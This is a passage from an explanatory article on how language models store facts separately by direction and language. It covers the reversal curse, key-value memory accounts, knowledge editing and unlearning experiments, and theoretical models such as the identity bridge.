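# How language models store the same fact separately by direction and by language

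## What does it mean for a model to store the same fact more than once?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. What it has learned about the world is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read a list of facts directly from them. It is therefore hard to tell whether a model that can state a fact in several ways stores it once or several times. A database keeps the capital of France in one row, and changing that row changes every answer that draws on it. A language model, by contrast, may answer a question in one direction but fail when it is reversed, or answer it in English but fail in Hindi. The number of copies matters to anyone who wants to correct a wrong fact or remove a private one, because changing one copy would leave the others in place.

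### One fact in four forms

Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space. Someone who speaks English and Russian and learns this fact can, in either language, say who Tereshkova was and name the first woman in space. For a language model, these are four different texts to complete.

| | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| English | "Valentina Tereshkova was" → the first woman to travel to space | "The first woman to travel to space was" → Valentina Tereshkova |
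| Russian | «Валентина Терешкова была» → первой женщиной в космосе | «Первой женщиной в космосе была» → Валентина Терешкова |

"Forward" means the order in which the fact appeared in training or in a researcher's later edit. Here, the name comes first.

Researchers write the content common to all four forms as a language-independent fact triple of subject, relation and object. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset for comparing languages in which each fact is one such triple, for instance a person, the relation BirthCity and a city. Templates turn each triple into sentences in up to 13 languages. Each relation also has an inverse, which swaps the subject and object, so (s, r, o) is true exactly when (o, r⁻¹, s) is true. For example, the inverse of "parent of" is "child of".

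A question with one right answer can have many when reversed. A person has one birthplace, but many people are born in the same city. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested the effect of direction with descriptions meant to fit exactly one person, such as "the first woman to travel to space". In such cases "A is B" and "B is A" state the same identity, and a conventional knowledge graph, which is a database of triples, treats them as equivalent.

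### How a fact gets into the weights

Most of these models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next in a text more probable. Training on the Tereshkova sentence therefore raises the probability of the description given the name, but it doesn't train the probability of the name given the description. Berglund and colleagues called models' failure to supply the name in such cases the reversal curse.

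The usual account of where the fact then sits starts from the architecture. A transformer carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward step (also called an MLP) works on each position alone. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the feed-forward step as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, its formula is

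FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector and f is a simple non-linear function. Each row of K is a key and each row of V is a value. The layer compares x with every key, and its output is the sum of all the values, each weighted by how strongly its key matched.

To check this reading, the team sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. Human annotators found at least one recognizable pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as fragments ending in the same word, while in the upper layers they more often involved meaning, such as text about television shows. But a typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of its individual values' top predictions. These results therefore do not show that each fact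 has its own slot.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to facts by treating the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as a memory that maps a whole key vector to a whole value vector. The key is the layer's internal activation at the last token of the subject's name, and the value encodes properties of that subject.

Their evidence came from a procedure called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on a factual prompt, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name. In further noisy runs, they restored the internal state from the clean run at one token and one layer at a time. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

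The key-value picture remains a working model. The 2025 paper *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the feed-forward layer. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use the key-value picture to describe what editing methods write, and treat recall as a multi-stage process.

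In this picture, Tereshkova's name produces a key, and the middle layers return a value that carries "first woman in space". The reverse question does not contain her name, so it produces a different key. The Russian forward question contains her name in Cyrillic, which the model splits into different tokens. Finding out whether those tokens lead to a similar key requires measurement.

### Three ways to change what a model answers

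Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained model without retraining it. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, computes a key for the subject by averaging over random snippets of text placed before the name. It then searches for a value vector that makes the model produce the new object, and alters the weight matrix so that the key returns this value, disturbing everything else in the matrix as little as possible. The edit residual is the difference between the new value and what the old weights returned for that key.

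*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method developed from ROME that spreads the change over several middle layers and can write thousands of facts at once. ROME, MEMIT and the later AlphaEdit are all locate-then-edit methods.

How far an edit should reach depends partly on how success is defined. The usual tests check whether the new answer appears for the edited prompt and for rewordings of it, and whether similar subjects keep their old answers. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which also requires the model to apply the new fact in any query whose answer logically depends on it. By that standard, an edit that doesn't carry over to the reverse question has failed, even if it scores perfectly on paraphrases.

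In-context editing supplies the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so the old answer comes back when the editing text is removed. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) defines the operation as joining the editing text and the question, in that order. IKE, the best-known method, also puts worked demonstrations in the prompt. The direction in which a fact is stated matters much less in context. Berglund and colleagues found that a model given "A is B" in its prompt can work out "B is A". In-context results therefore show what a model can do with a fact in its prompt, but tell us little about how the weights store one.

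Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model lose chosen facts. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, set up a test with 200 invented authors, whose biographies they taught to a model and then tried to remove in part. The simplest recipe runs training backwards, adjusting the weights to make the old answers less probable. Left to itself, this also damages facts that nobody meant to remove, so other recipes add a term that protects them. One of these minimizes

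L = −L(forget set) + L(retain set)

where each L on the right is the ordinary training loss, averaged over the facts to remove or the facts to keep. Another trains the model to reply that it does not know. The ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set, and none of the four recipes in the study produced one.

### One store, several stores, or one store with several ways in

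Suppose the model holds the Tereshkova fact once and reads it in several ways. Ifergan and colleagues describe this end of the range as a single representation that the model decodes into different languages. Verma and colleagues call the language-neutral space it assumes an "interlingua". An edit to any one form should then show up in all of them. If a researcher edits the English forward form so that Tereshkova becomes the first woman to climb Everest, the Russian forward question should also return Everest, and the question about the first woman in space should stop returning her name. Deleting the fact in English should remove all four forms.

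At the other end of the range, the model holds separate copies, one for each direction, each language, or each combination of the two. Training has to write every copy, and a correction has to change every copy. After the Everest edit, the other three forms would keep their old answers, so the model would contradict itself depending on how a user asked. If a fact were deleted only in English, a user could still retrieve it in Russian. Meng and colleagues took this view of direction in the ROME paper, where they regarded "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reversal as separately stored, so that changing both takes two edits.

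In an intermediate arrangement, the model stores the content once but needs a separate read-out for each form, a step that goes from that wording to the shared content and then to text. Changing the content affects every form that has a working read-out, while changing the English read-out affects only English answers and leaves the content available in Russian. A shared store can therefore look like separate stores when an experiment alters only a read-out. The model can also fail to answer in a form if training never built a read-out for it.

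Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can store a fact it cannot produce on request. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions and answers about half of those people. When each person had only one fixed biography, the models could reproduce the text but almost always failed questions about the other half. Accuracy on those questions rose sharply when the training data included reworded or reshuffled biographies.

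A model may share one copy of a fact between some languages but not others. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba, 2024) compared neuron activity in multilingual BERT, which fills in blanks instead of predicting the next token. For a question about where William Pitt the Younger worked, English and German showed similar patterns of active neurons, and so did Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed from each other. If neuron activity is a fair guide to storage, the model has more than one copy of that fact, but not a separate copy for each of the four languages.

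### What each kind of evidence can show

The easiest evidence to collect is the model's answers. Giving the same answer to the same question in several languages is called consistency, and Ifergan and colleagues point out that separate copies of a fact would produce it just as well as a shared one. If the training text included both an English and a Russian account of Tereshkova's flight, correct answers in both languages don't show whether the model stored the fact once or twice. Wrong answers are ambiguous too, as the biography experiment shows. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the model gave the correct name a higher probability than a random one. This can detect knowledge too weak to produce a correct answer, but they warn that it could still miss an inference the model had drawn, because models learn to predict what people would write.

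Stronger evidence comes from altering one form of a fact and checking whether the others change too, an effect known as transfer. Ifergan and colleagues edited a fact to a false answer in one language and checked whether the model gave the same false answer in other languages. Using a false answer makes the test stronger because a correct answer in Russian could come from Russian training text, whereas a false answer picked at random almost certainly came from the edit. They treat this transfer as a measure of representation sharing, meaning the use of one internal encoding for several languages.

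When the false answer does not transfer, the result is harder to interpret, because the editing method may be the cause. Ifergan and colleagues tried three methods and found that their results correlated at 0.87, so a quirk of one method is an unlikely explanation, though all three could share a weakness. Deletion has a similar problem. Maini and colleagues describe an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model starts to answer wrongly but gives the old answer as much probability as before.

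An edit can also work at a layer other than the one where the fact is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a given layer and how well an edit at that layer worked. The two were almost unrelated, and at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Edits to early-to-middle layers succeeded even for facts that tracing placed elsewhere.

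Meng and colleagues had reported the opposite, that edits work best at the locations tracing identifies, but they compared averages over many facts, and the agreement disappears when facts are compared one at a time. Hase and colleagues used short English prompts and two fairly small models, so larger models could differ. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. If so, the old Tereshkova fact may survive an edit. When a Russian question still returns the old answer, the model could then be retrieving it from the same store it used for the English question before the edit, through a path the edit doesn't affect. A failed transfer therefore doesn't show that the model stores the fact separately for each language.

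The remaining kind of evidence is internal geometry, which researchers study by comparing the model's vectors directly instead of its answers. Zhao and colleagues compared which neurons were active. Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to find which tokens' vectors carried a person's details. Verma and colleagues compared the keys that English and Hindi versions of a question produce, and the residuals that an edit in each language would need. Such measurements can reveal overlap or separation that the answers would not. But similar activity in two languages does not prove that either answer depends on it, and a probe may pick up information that the model never uses. The caution about edit sites also applies to the keys and residuals, because they come from the layers where editing methods write.

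## Does a model that learns "A is B" also learn "B is A"?

A left-to-right model trained on text that states a fact in only one order learns to answer in that order, but usually learns nothing that helps it answer in the other. Three research groups found this in 2023 using different methods. Models trained on large parts of the web still answer many reverse questions correctly, but it is less clear what that implies about how they store the facts.

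### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues needed facts that no model could have seen, so they had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions and paired them at random. For example, they made Daphne Barrington the director of "A Journey Through Time" and Uriah Hawthorne the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They then fine-tuned existing models on these facts, continuing the models' training on a small new set of texts.

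The dataset had three subsets of 30 facts each. In one subset the name always came before the description, and in another the description always came first. The remaining subset stated each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could pick up the general pattern that a fact may appear either way round. Every fact appeared in 30 wordings for each order used, which made 3,600 short documents in all. The test used new prompts and accepted only exact matches. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, the largest model in the experiment, scored as follows:

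| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a long description is harder to match word for word than a name. That doesn't explain the 0.0% beside it, because in that test the model only had to produce a name.

The team also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name, using four sizes of GPT-3 and three training runs for each. None of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and the random name was slightly more probable in 11 of them.

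They also looked for a setting in which the models would generalize, varying the learning rate and batch size, repeating the experiment on Llama-7B, and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents. They tried replacing ordinary fine-tuning with prompt tuning, which leaves the weights alone and trains a short prefix to the prompt. In every case, the models did no better than guessing in the reverse direction. The team acknowledges that an untried setting might still work, but the scores didn't improve with model size either.

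Another experiment used pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web", instead of names and descriptions. The researchers trained some Llama models on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" and others on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of the 1,100 pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer. The other 100 pairs served as the test. Models trained on question-first instructions scored above 80%, and those trained on answer-first instructions scored below 7%. The researchers attribute even those few correct answers to chance, since a model that picks a plausible answer from its training data will occasionally be right.

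### Tom Cruise's mother

To test whether the problem also affects facts learned from real text, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It named them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

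*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that "A is B" is only shorthand, and that swapping A and B may produce a statement that the original fact does not support. For example, a parent can have several children, so when asked to name a celebrity's parent's child, GPT-4 could have correctly named the celebrity's sibling. To allow for this, the researchers testing GPT-4 asked each question ten times and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once.

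The two percentages come from different sets of questions. The 1,573 pairs are the ones GPT-4 answered correctly in the forward direction, so its scores on those pairs are 100% forward and 33% in reverse. Selecting pairs this way probably exaggerates the drop, since some of the correct forward answers will have been lucky. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals, which would lower its score when the parent is not famous. The team tested this with Llama-1 base models, which had received no such training, and those models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

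The main weakness of this experiment is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, so the team calls its conclusion tentative. The team suspects that the text mostly put the celebrity's name first, because web pages about Tom Cruise mention his mother but few pages start with her. In the fine-tuning experiments, the team controlled the text, but the facts were artificial and the models learned them at the end of training.

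### Training from scratch, and tracing the training text

Allen-Zhu and Li removed the uncertainty about training data by controlling all of it. In another paper in their series, they again trained models from scratch on invented biographies, then on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. Each biography began with the person's name, followed by six details such as birth date, university and employer. This time the questions went from the details to the name, such as "Who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton?"

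Accuracy was close to zero on all ten types of reverse question, including the easiest, which supplied all six details and asked only for a first name. Rewording and shuffling the biographies had helped with forward questions but made no difference here. Mixing the questions into the initial training didn't help either, nor did using 50 times as much data and a model more than five times as large. Accuracy rose only when the biographies placed some of the details before the name, so the questions no longer reversed the order in the training text.

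The paper also gives an example from real text. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. The novel is widely available online, but its sentences always appear in the same order.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examined models of up to 52 billion parameters that had finished ordinary pretraining. An influence function estimates how much a model's probability for an answer would change if a given passage were added to its training text. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the passages with the most influence on the answer "George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name.

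The researchers then wrote their own passages and measured how much each one influenced the model's completion of a prompt. One prompt was about the first President of the Republic of Astrobia, and its completion was Zorald Pfaff, both invented. Reworded passages kept their influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Passages that began with the name had much less influence, and deleting the part about the presidency from one of them hardly changed its influence. That passage had therefore only made the words "Zorald Pfaff" a little more likely in general, without linking them to the office.

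The order of the two languages mattered in translation too. For a prompt asking for an English-to-Mandarin translation, the most influential passages mostly had English text followed by its Mandarin version. In one example, swapping the two halves cut the influence from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. A passage that showed translation in one direction therefore did little for translation in the other.

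Influence functions describe small changes around the finished weights, so they could miss learning that depends on several parts of a network changing together. The team says that models might still generalize across word orders in ways the method can't detect. However, Berglund and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models in full and did not find this generalization either. All three groups offer partial explanations for why left-to-right training has this effect.

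### When the reversal works

The models can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues repeated the celebrity test with each fact written into the prompt, after three worked examples. Every size of GPT-3 then scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the entire celebrity dataset, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and had it choose among four names by probability. The model was almost always right with the dataset in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning, although random guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model preferred the names it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence in training, whatever the question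 was.

They also found a limited exception. They built a network of 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones, and replaced the words with nonsense so that the model couldn't draw on anything it had read before. Fine-tuning alone then produced some correct reversals, more than expected by chance. They explain this by the indirect evidence that other facts in the network provide. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and also "eagles have wings" has a second clue that eagles are birds, even if no text states that directly. Facts in ordinary text are more like this connected network than like a set of facts about 30 unconnected celebrities. However, the result comes from a single model, and supplying the documents in the prompt still worked considerably better.

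Showing the model candidate answers also makes a large difference. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the celebrity facts and tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range of scores across the six models, in percent. The score for open questions is the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply. Chance on the multiple-choice questions is 25%.

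| Order in the training text | The question gives | Open question | Four options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | the name | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name, then description | the description | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description, then name | the name | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |
| Description, then name | the description | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

Open-ended questions reproduce the reversal curse. On multiple-choice questions, models trained on sentences that put the name first did about equally well in both directions. Models trained on sentences that put the description first did no better than guessing in both directions, even on questions they answered almost perfectly without options. Two models with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

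Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start recall from names. When the models were asked to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, that fact began with a name in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. Attention measurements also showed more information flowing to the answer from the names than from the descriptions. If the training text put names first, a model can recall what it learned about the four names in the options and choose the one whose description matches the question. If the training text put descriptions first, starting from a name doesn't help the model recall the right description. One such model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, a wrong option, had composed "Abyssal Melodies", and chose him.

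This account doesn't explain why writing out a fact first made the name-first models worse at choosing a name from a description. LLaMA2-13B's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 48.9%. Perhaps writing about one name leads a model to choose it before comparing it with the others. Longer training did not reduce the bias, and training on multiple-choice questions helped only with the people in those questions.

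Lampinen and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both tested models with four candidate names. Lampinen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the names without putting them in the prompt, and the fine-tuned model failed. Lin and colleagues listed the names in the question, and their models succeeded if they had learned the facts with the name first. Having the name in the prompt helps because the model can then use the forward association it learned, from name to description.

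### Reverse questions in recent models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the problem remains in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for whatever comes later in the source text, and a reverse question asks for what comes first. For the Scottish band Love and Money, the direct question asks which bassist formed the band with three former members of Friends Again. The reverse question gives the bassist, Bobby Paterson, and asks for the band.

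The study tested storage and recall separately. A model passed the storage test for a fact if it could supply the answer after reading the article's opening, up to the point where the answer appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed for 95% to 98% of the facts. In the recall test, models answered without the article. They had eight attempts at each of two phrasings of a question, and passed if they were right on more than half of the attempts at each phrasing.

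Without a reasoning stage, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored by this standard when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. The gap remained when the researchers counted every fact, including those that failed the storage test, and when they compared only answers of the same kind, such as people with people. GPT-5's nine-point gap is far smaller than GPT-4's gap on celebrity parents, but the two tests used different facts and rules, so the figures don't measure progress between the two models.

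The disadvantage disappeared in multiple choice, where nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones and the other four did about equally well on both.

The gap also shrank when models could reason before answering (called "thinking"). GPT-5 gained 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which narrowed the gap from nine points to two. Several other leading models improved in the same way, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Gemma 3 models did not. The improvement is surprising because answering these questions requires only a single fact, such as which band Paterson helped to form, and no chain of deductions.

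Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps with such simple questions. The extra tokens may give the model more computation, whatever they contain. The researchers tested this by replacing the reasoning with a short filler sequence. The reasoning may also bring up related facts that make the right answer easier to find. Calderon and colleagues report that both mechanisms contribute.

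### Stored both ways, or written both ways?

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. They argue that a model with no link from B back to A should struggle with reverse questions in every format. Since the model recognizes the right answer among four options, they infer that the link exists and the model can't find it when it has to produce the answer unaided. They compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Consistent with this view, thinking helped reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but far fewer of the facts that had failed the storage test.

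But a forward link alone would produce the same success in multiple choice. The models that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned had read each name-first fact only in that order. They almost never produced the right name unaided, but they chose it from four options in about 65% to 78% of cases. If they started from the names in the options, they didn't need a backward link. The storage test doesn't settle the matter either, because the model again works forwards, reading the beginning of the article and supplying what comes next.

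Thinking could work through the same forward link. A model reasoning about bands from Glasgow in the 1980s may write down "Love and Money" as one candidate, and once the name is in its text it can recall the bassist. Allen-Zhu and Li saw GPT-4 do something similar with the Bible. Asked for the verse before a given one, it wrote out the verse number, subtracted one and recited the verse with that number. This works because Bible texts print verse numbers both before and after the verses. Such a workaround does not show that the model had stored the reverse link.

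Berglund's comparison of probabilities is also evidence that the model hadn't stored the reverse of newly learned facts. If it had stored the reverse but had trouble retrieving it, the correct name should have been somewhat more likely than a random one, and it wasn't. The evidence is weaker for facts that appear thousands of times in pretraining, because that much repetition may form links that 30 invented sentences don't.

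A forward link alone can't explain how GPT-5 answered 74% of the reverse questions without answer options or reasoning first. The simplest explanation is that the training text contained many of these facts in both orders. A band's history, for example, appears in reviews, interviews and articles about its members as well as on Wikipedia. Berglund and colleagues expected this to hide the reversal curse for well-known facts and leave it visible for obscure ones. Some reverse questions also contained extra clues. Because many films premiere at a festival, one question asking for a film also named its director, Paola Cortellesi, so a model could recall the title from her name without any link from the festival.

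Some evidence ties the asymmetry to the training text. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) used the OLMo models, whose training data is public, to estimate how often each person or thing appears in that data. The models readily recognized a fact when its subject was common and its object rare, but struggled with the same fact reversed. The size of the frequency gap correlated strongly with performance, and Llama and Qwen models showed the same asymmetry. But the study estimated how often names occur, not the order in which facts appear, and a correlation can't show that text in both orders taught the models both directions.

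Web-trained models probably answer reverse questions because they saw text in both orders. The controlled experiments found almost no reversal unless the training data included both orders, or at least related facts that gave an indirect route to the answer. A sharper test would be to find facts that appear in only one order in a model's training data and ask the reverse questions. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues proposed something similar, using existing records of where each person or thing is mentioned in the training data of two open models, GPT-J and BLOOM. If a model could answer such questions without answer options or time to reason, it would have learned a direction that its training text never stated.

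## Why does left-to-right training leave the reverse direction unlearned?

Every explanation of the reversal curse starts from the fact that training on "A is B" rewards predicting B after A, but never A after B. The explanations differ on whether this asymmetry is the whole cause, or whether transformers also fail to treat a name as the same thing when they read it and when they produce it.

### What the training signal rewards

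An autoregressive model gives a text a probability by multiplying one factor per token:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This way of splitting up the probability is a factorization. Take "Alice's husband is Bob", treat each name as one token and leave out the words between them. The training loss for this text is then

−log p(Alice) − log p(Bob | Alice)

When a model trains on a text that begins with Alice and then mentions Bob, training lowers the loss by making Alice more likely at the start and Bob more likely after Alice. The loss has no term for p(Alice | Bob).

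In principle the model could still work out the reverse direction, because p(Alice) · p(Bob | Alice) equals p(Bob) · p(Alice | Bob). A model that had learned how likely the two names are to occur together could derive either conditional probability. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, found that next-token training does not produce such a model. They treat the reversal curse as one case of this failure, and report that neither larger models nor training on reversed tokens makes recall reliable.

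Berglund and colleagues suggest that a weight update on "A is B" may slightly change the model's representation of A to include information about B. It would make sense for the same update to add information about A to the representation of B. But they call the update "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicted B from A, not on any later need to predict A from B. They add that a model could still have learned from many other facts to store such information symmetrically.

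*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* offers a similar hypothesis, that the lower layers process tokens already read while the top layers work out the details of the next token. In "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the lower layers would handle the office and the top layers the name. If the sentence starts with Washington, the lower layers would handle his name instead. Different layers don't share weights, so a change in how the lower layers represent Washington does not directly change how the top layers produce his name.

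*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this argument for very small models. The simplest model reads one token x and gives each possible next token y the score xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix of trainable weights. If every token has its own coordinate, the score for Bob after Alice is a single entry of Θ, in Alice's row and Bob's column. A training step on "Alice, Bob" raises that entry and lowers the others in Alice's row. The gradient is zero in every other row, including Bob's, which is the row needed to answer the reverse question.

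Their main theorem shows that the failure can persist even when the training data contains every pair in both orders except one, which appears only forwards. If the token vectors are fixed and nearly perpendicular to each other, the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the missing reversal stays high. This resembles GPT-3's failure to reverse facts about invented celebrities after training on other celebrities in both orders. A loss function that treated both orders alike would remove the asymmetry, but training on "John is tall" would then also teach the model to write "tall is John".

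### A worked example with two couples

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analyze a slightly richer model, a transformer with one layer. It reads an entity and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and scores every entity as a possible answer. They fix the attention so that both tokens count equally, which makes the scores

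½ W (z_entity + z_relation)

Each z is the vector for a token, and W is the product of two trainable matrices. Every entity has its own coordinate, and so does "husband". The vector for "wife" is the negative of the vector for "husband". This choice is based on the finding that relations between words often correspond to directions in a model's vector space, with opposite relations pointing in opposite directions.

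Many different matrices W would answer all the training questions correctly. According to an earlier theorem, among the matrices that score each right answer above every wrong one by a fixed margin, gradient descent tends towards one with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is small when a few simple patterns can describe the matrix.

Suppose the training data contains two facts: Alice's husband is Bob, and Carol's husband is Dan. The smallest-norm solution is below, with every weight multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions. Each column shows what one input token adds to the score of each possible answer.

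| Answer | "Alice" | "Carol" | "Bob" | "Dan" | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The scores for Alice's husband are the sum of the "Alice" and "husband" columns. Bob scores 9 and everyone else scores −3, so the model answers correctly. The scores for Bob's wife are the "Bob" column minus the "husband" column. Alice and Carol both score 2, while Bob and Dan both score −2, so the model has learned that the answer is one of the wives, but not which one. The four weights that would link each husband to his own wife, in the "Bob" and "Dan" columns and the rows for Alice and Carol, are all zero.

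Ma and colleagues prove that this tie occurs with two or more pairs, provided the smallest-norm solution is unique. When they trained such a model on ten pairs, its weights matched the prediction and its ranking of the reverse answers never improved. The tie also fits the finding that GPT-3 gave the right celebrity's name no more probability than a random name.

### Adding sentences that carry no information

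The paper's remedy is to add training examples that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Other researchers had introduced this "identity bridge" for questions that require two reasoning steps. These examples contain no information about who is married to whom. In the one-layer model, the identity relation has a vector of zeros, because it amounts to applying "husband" and then "wife".

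The new examples require Alice's column to favor Alice and Bob's column to favor Bob. The following weights meet all the requirements for the two couples:

| Answer | "Alice" | "Carol" | "Bob" | "Dan" | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Carol | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bob | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dan | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When asked for Alice's husband, the model still answers Bob, who scores 1, while Alice and Dan score 0 and Carol scores −1. For Bob's wife, subtracting the "husband" column from the "Bob" column now gives Alice 1, Bob and Carol 0, and Dan −1. The model therefore correctly answers Alice, although no training example linked Bob to Alice in that order.

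The preference for a small norm explains why training would fill in these weights. Four numbers describe how well the matrix separates the two couples: how much more strongly "Alice" supports Alice than Carol and Bob than Dan, and the same two comparisons for "Bob". With forward facts only, only the link from "Alice" to Bob has to be at least 1. The identity examples add the same requirement for the link from each name to itself. If these three numbers are 1 and the link from "Bob" to Alice stays at 0, this part of the norm is √5, or about 2.24. If that link rises to 1, all four numbers are equal and this part falls to 2.

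Raising the link also slightly increases the rest of the norm, so for two couples the smallest-norm solution sets the link to about 0.4 instead of the 1 in the table. Ma and colleagues prove that the link is always above zero, which is enough for the model to answer correctly.

Real models benefit less. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 randomly matched couples, and separately on 100 parents and children. Forward facts alone left accuracy on reverse questions at about zero, while the identity bridge raised it to about 50%. The wording of the added sentences mattered a great deal:

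- With "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts.
- With "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of each forward fact, it reached 50%.

The wording that worked gives the model a chain of associations. Alice's husband has the name Bob and has a wife called Alice, so someone else with the name Bob probably has a wife called Alice too. Models can sometimes make this kind of inference from separate training facts. For example, a model that has learned that people living in Japan speak Japanese may apply this to a new resident.

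The successful sentence also trains the model to output Alice's name when asked for a wife. If the model internally resolves "Alice's husband" to Bob, the sentence works much like a reverse example. Ma and colleagues correctly note that they never showed the model a husband's name followed by his wife's, but the training signal is not purely forward.

They identify the main limit as a shortcut in which the model copies the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. The model learned this shortcut within a few training steps, mostly dropped it, and then slowly returned to it. Accuracy also fell with name length, from close to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers to about 50% for ordinary two-token names and about 10% for three-token names. It also depended on weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. Accuracy was 12% at a setting of 0.15, 55% at 0.30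 and 33% at 0.45.

### Is it a problem of recognizing the same entity?

The effect of name length is hard to explain with a theory in which each entity is a single vector. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, focus on how a model gets from a name to the entity it refers to. They take the term "binding problem" from cognitive science and neuroscience, where it means the problem of how a brain or a network combines scattered information into one concept.

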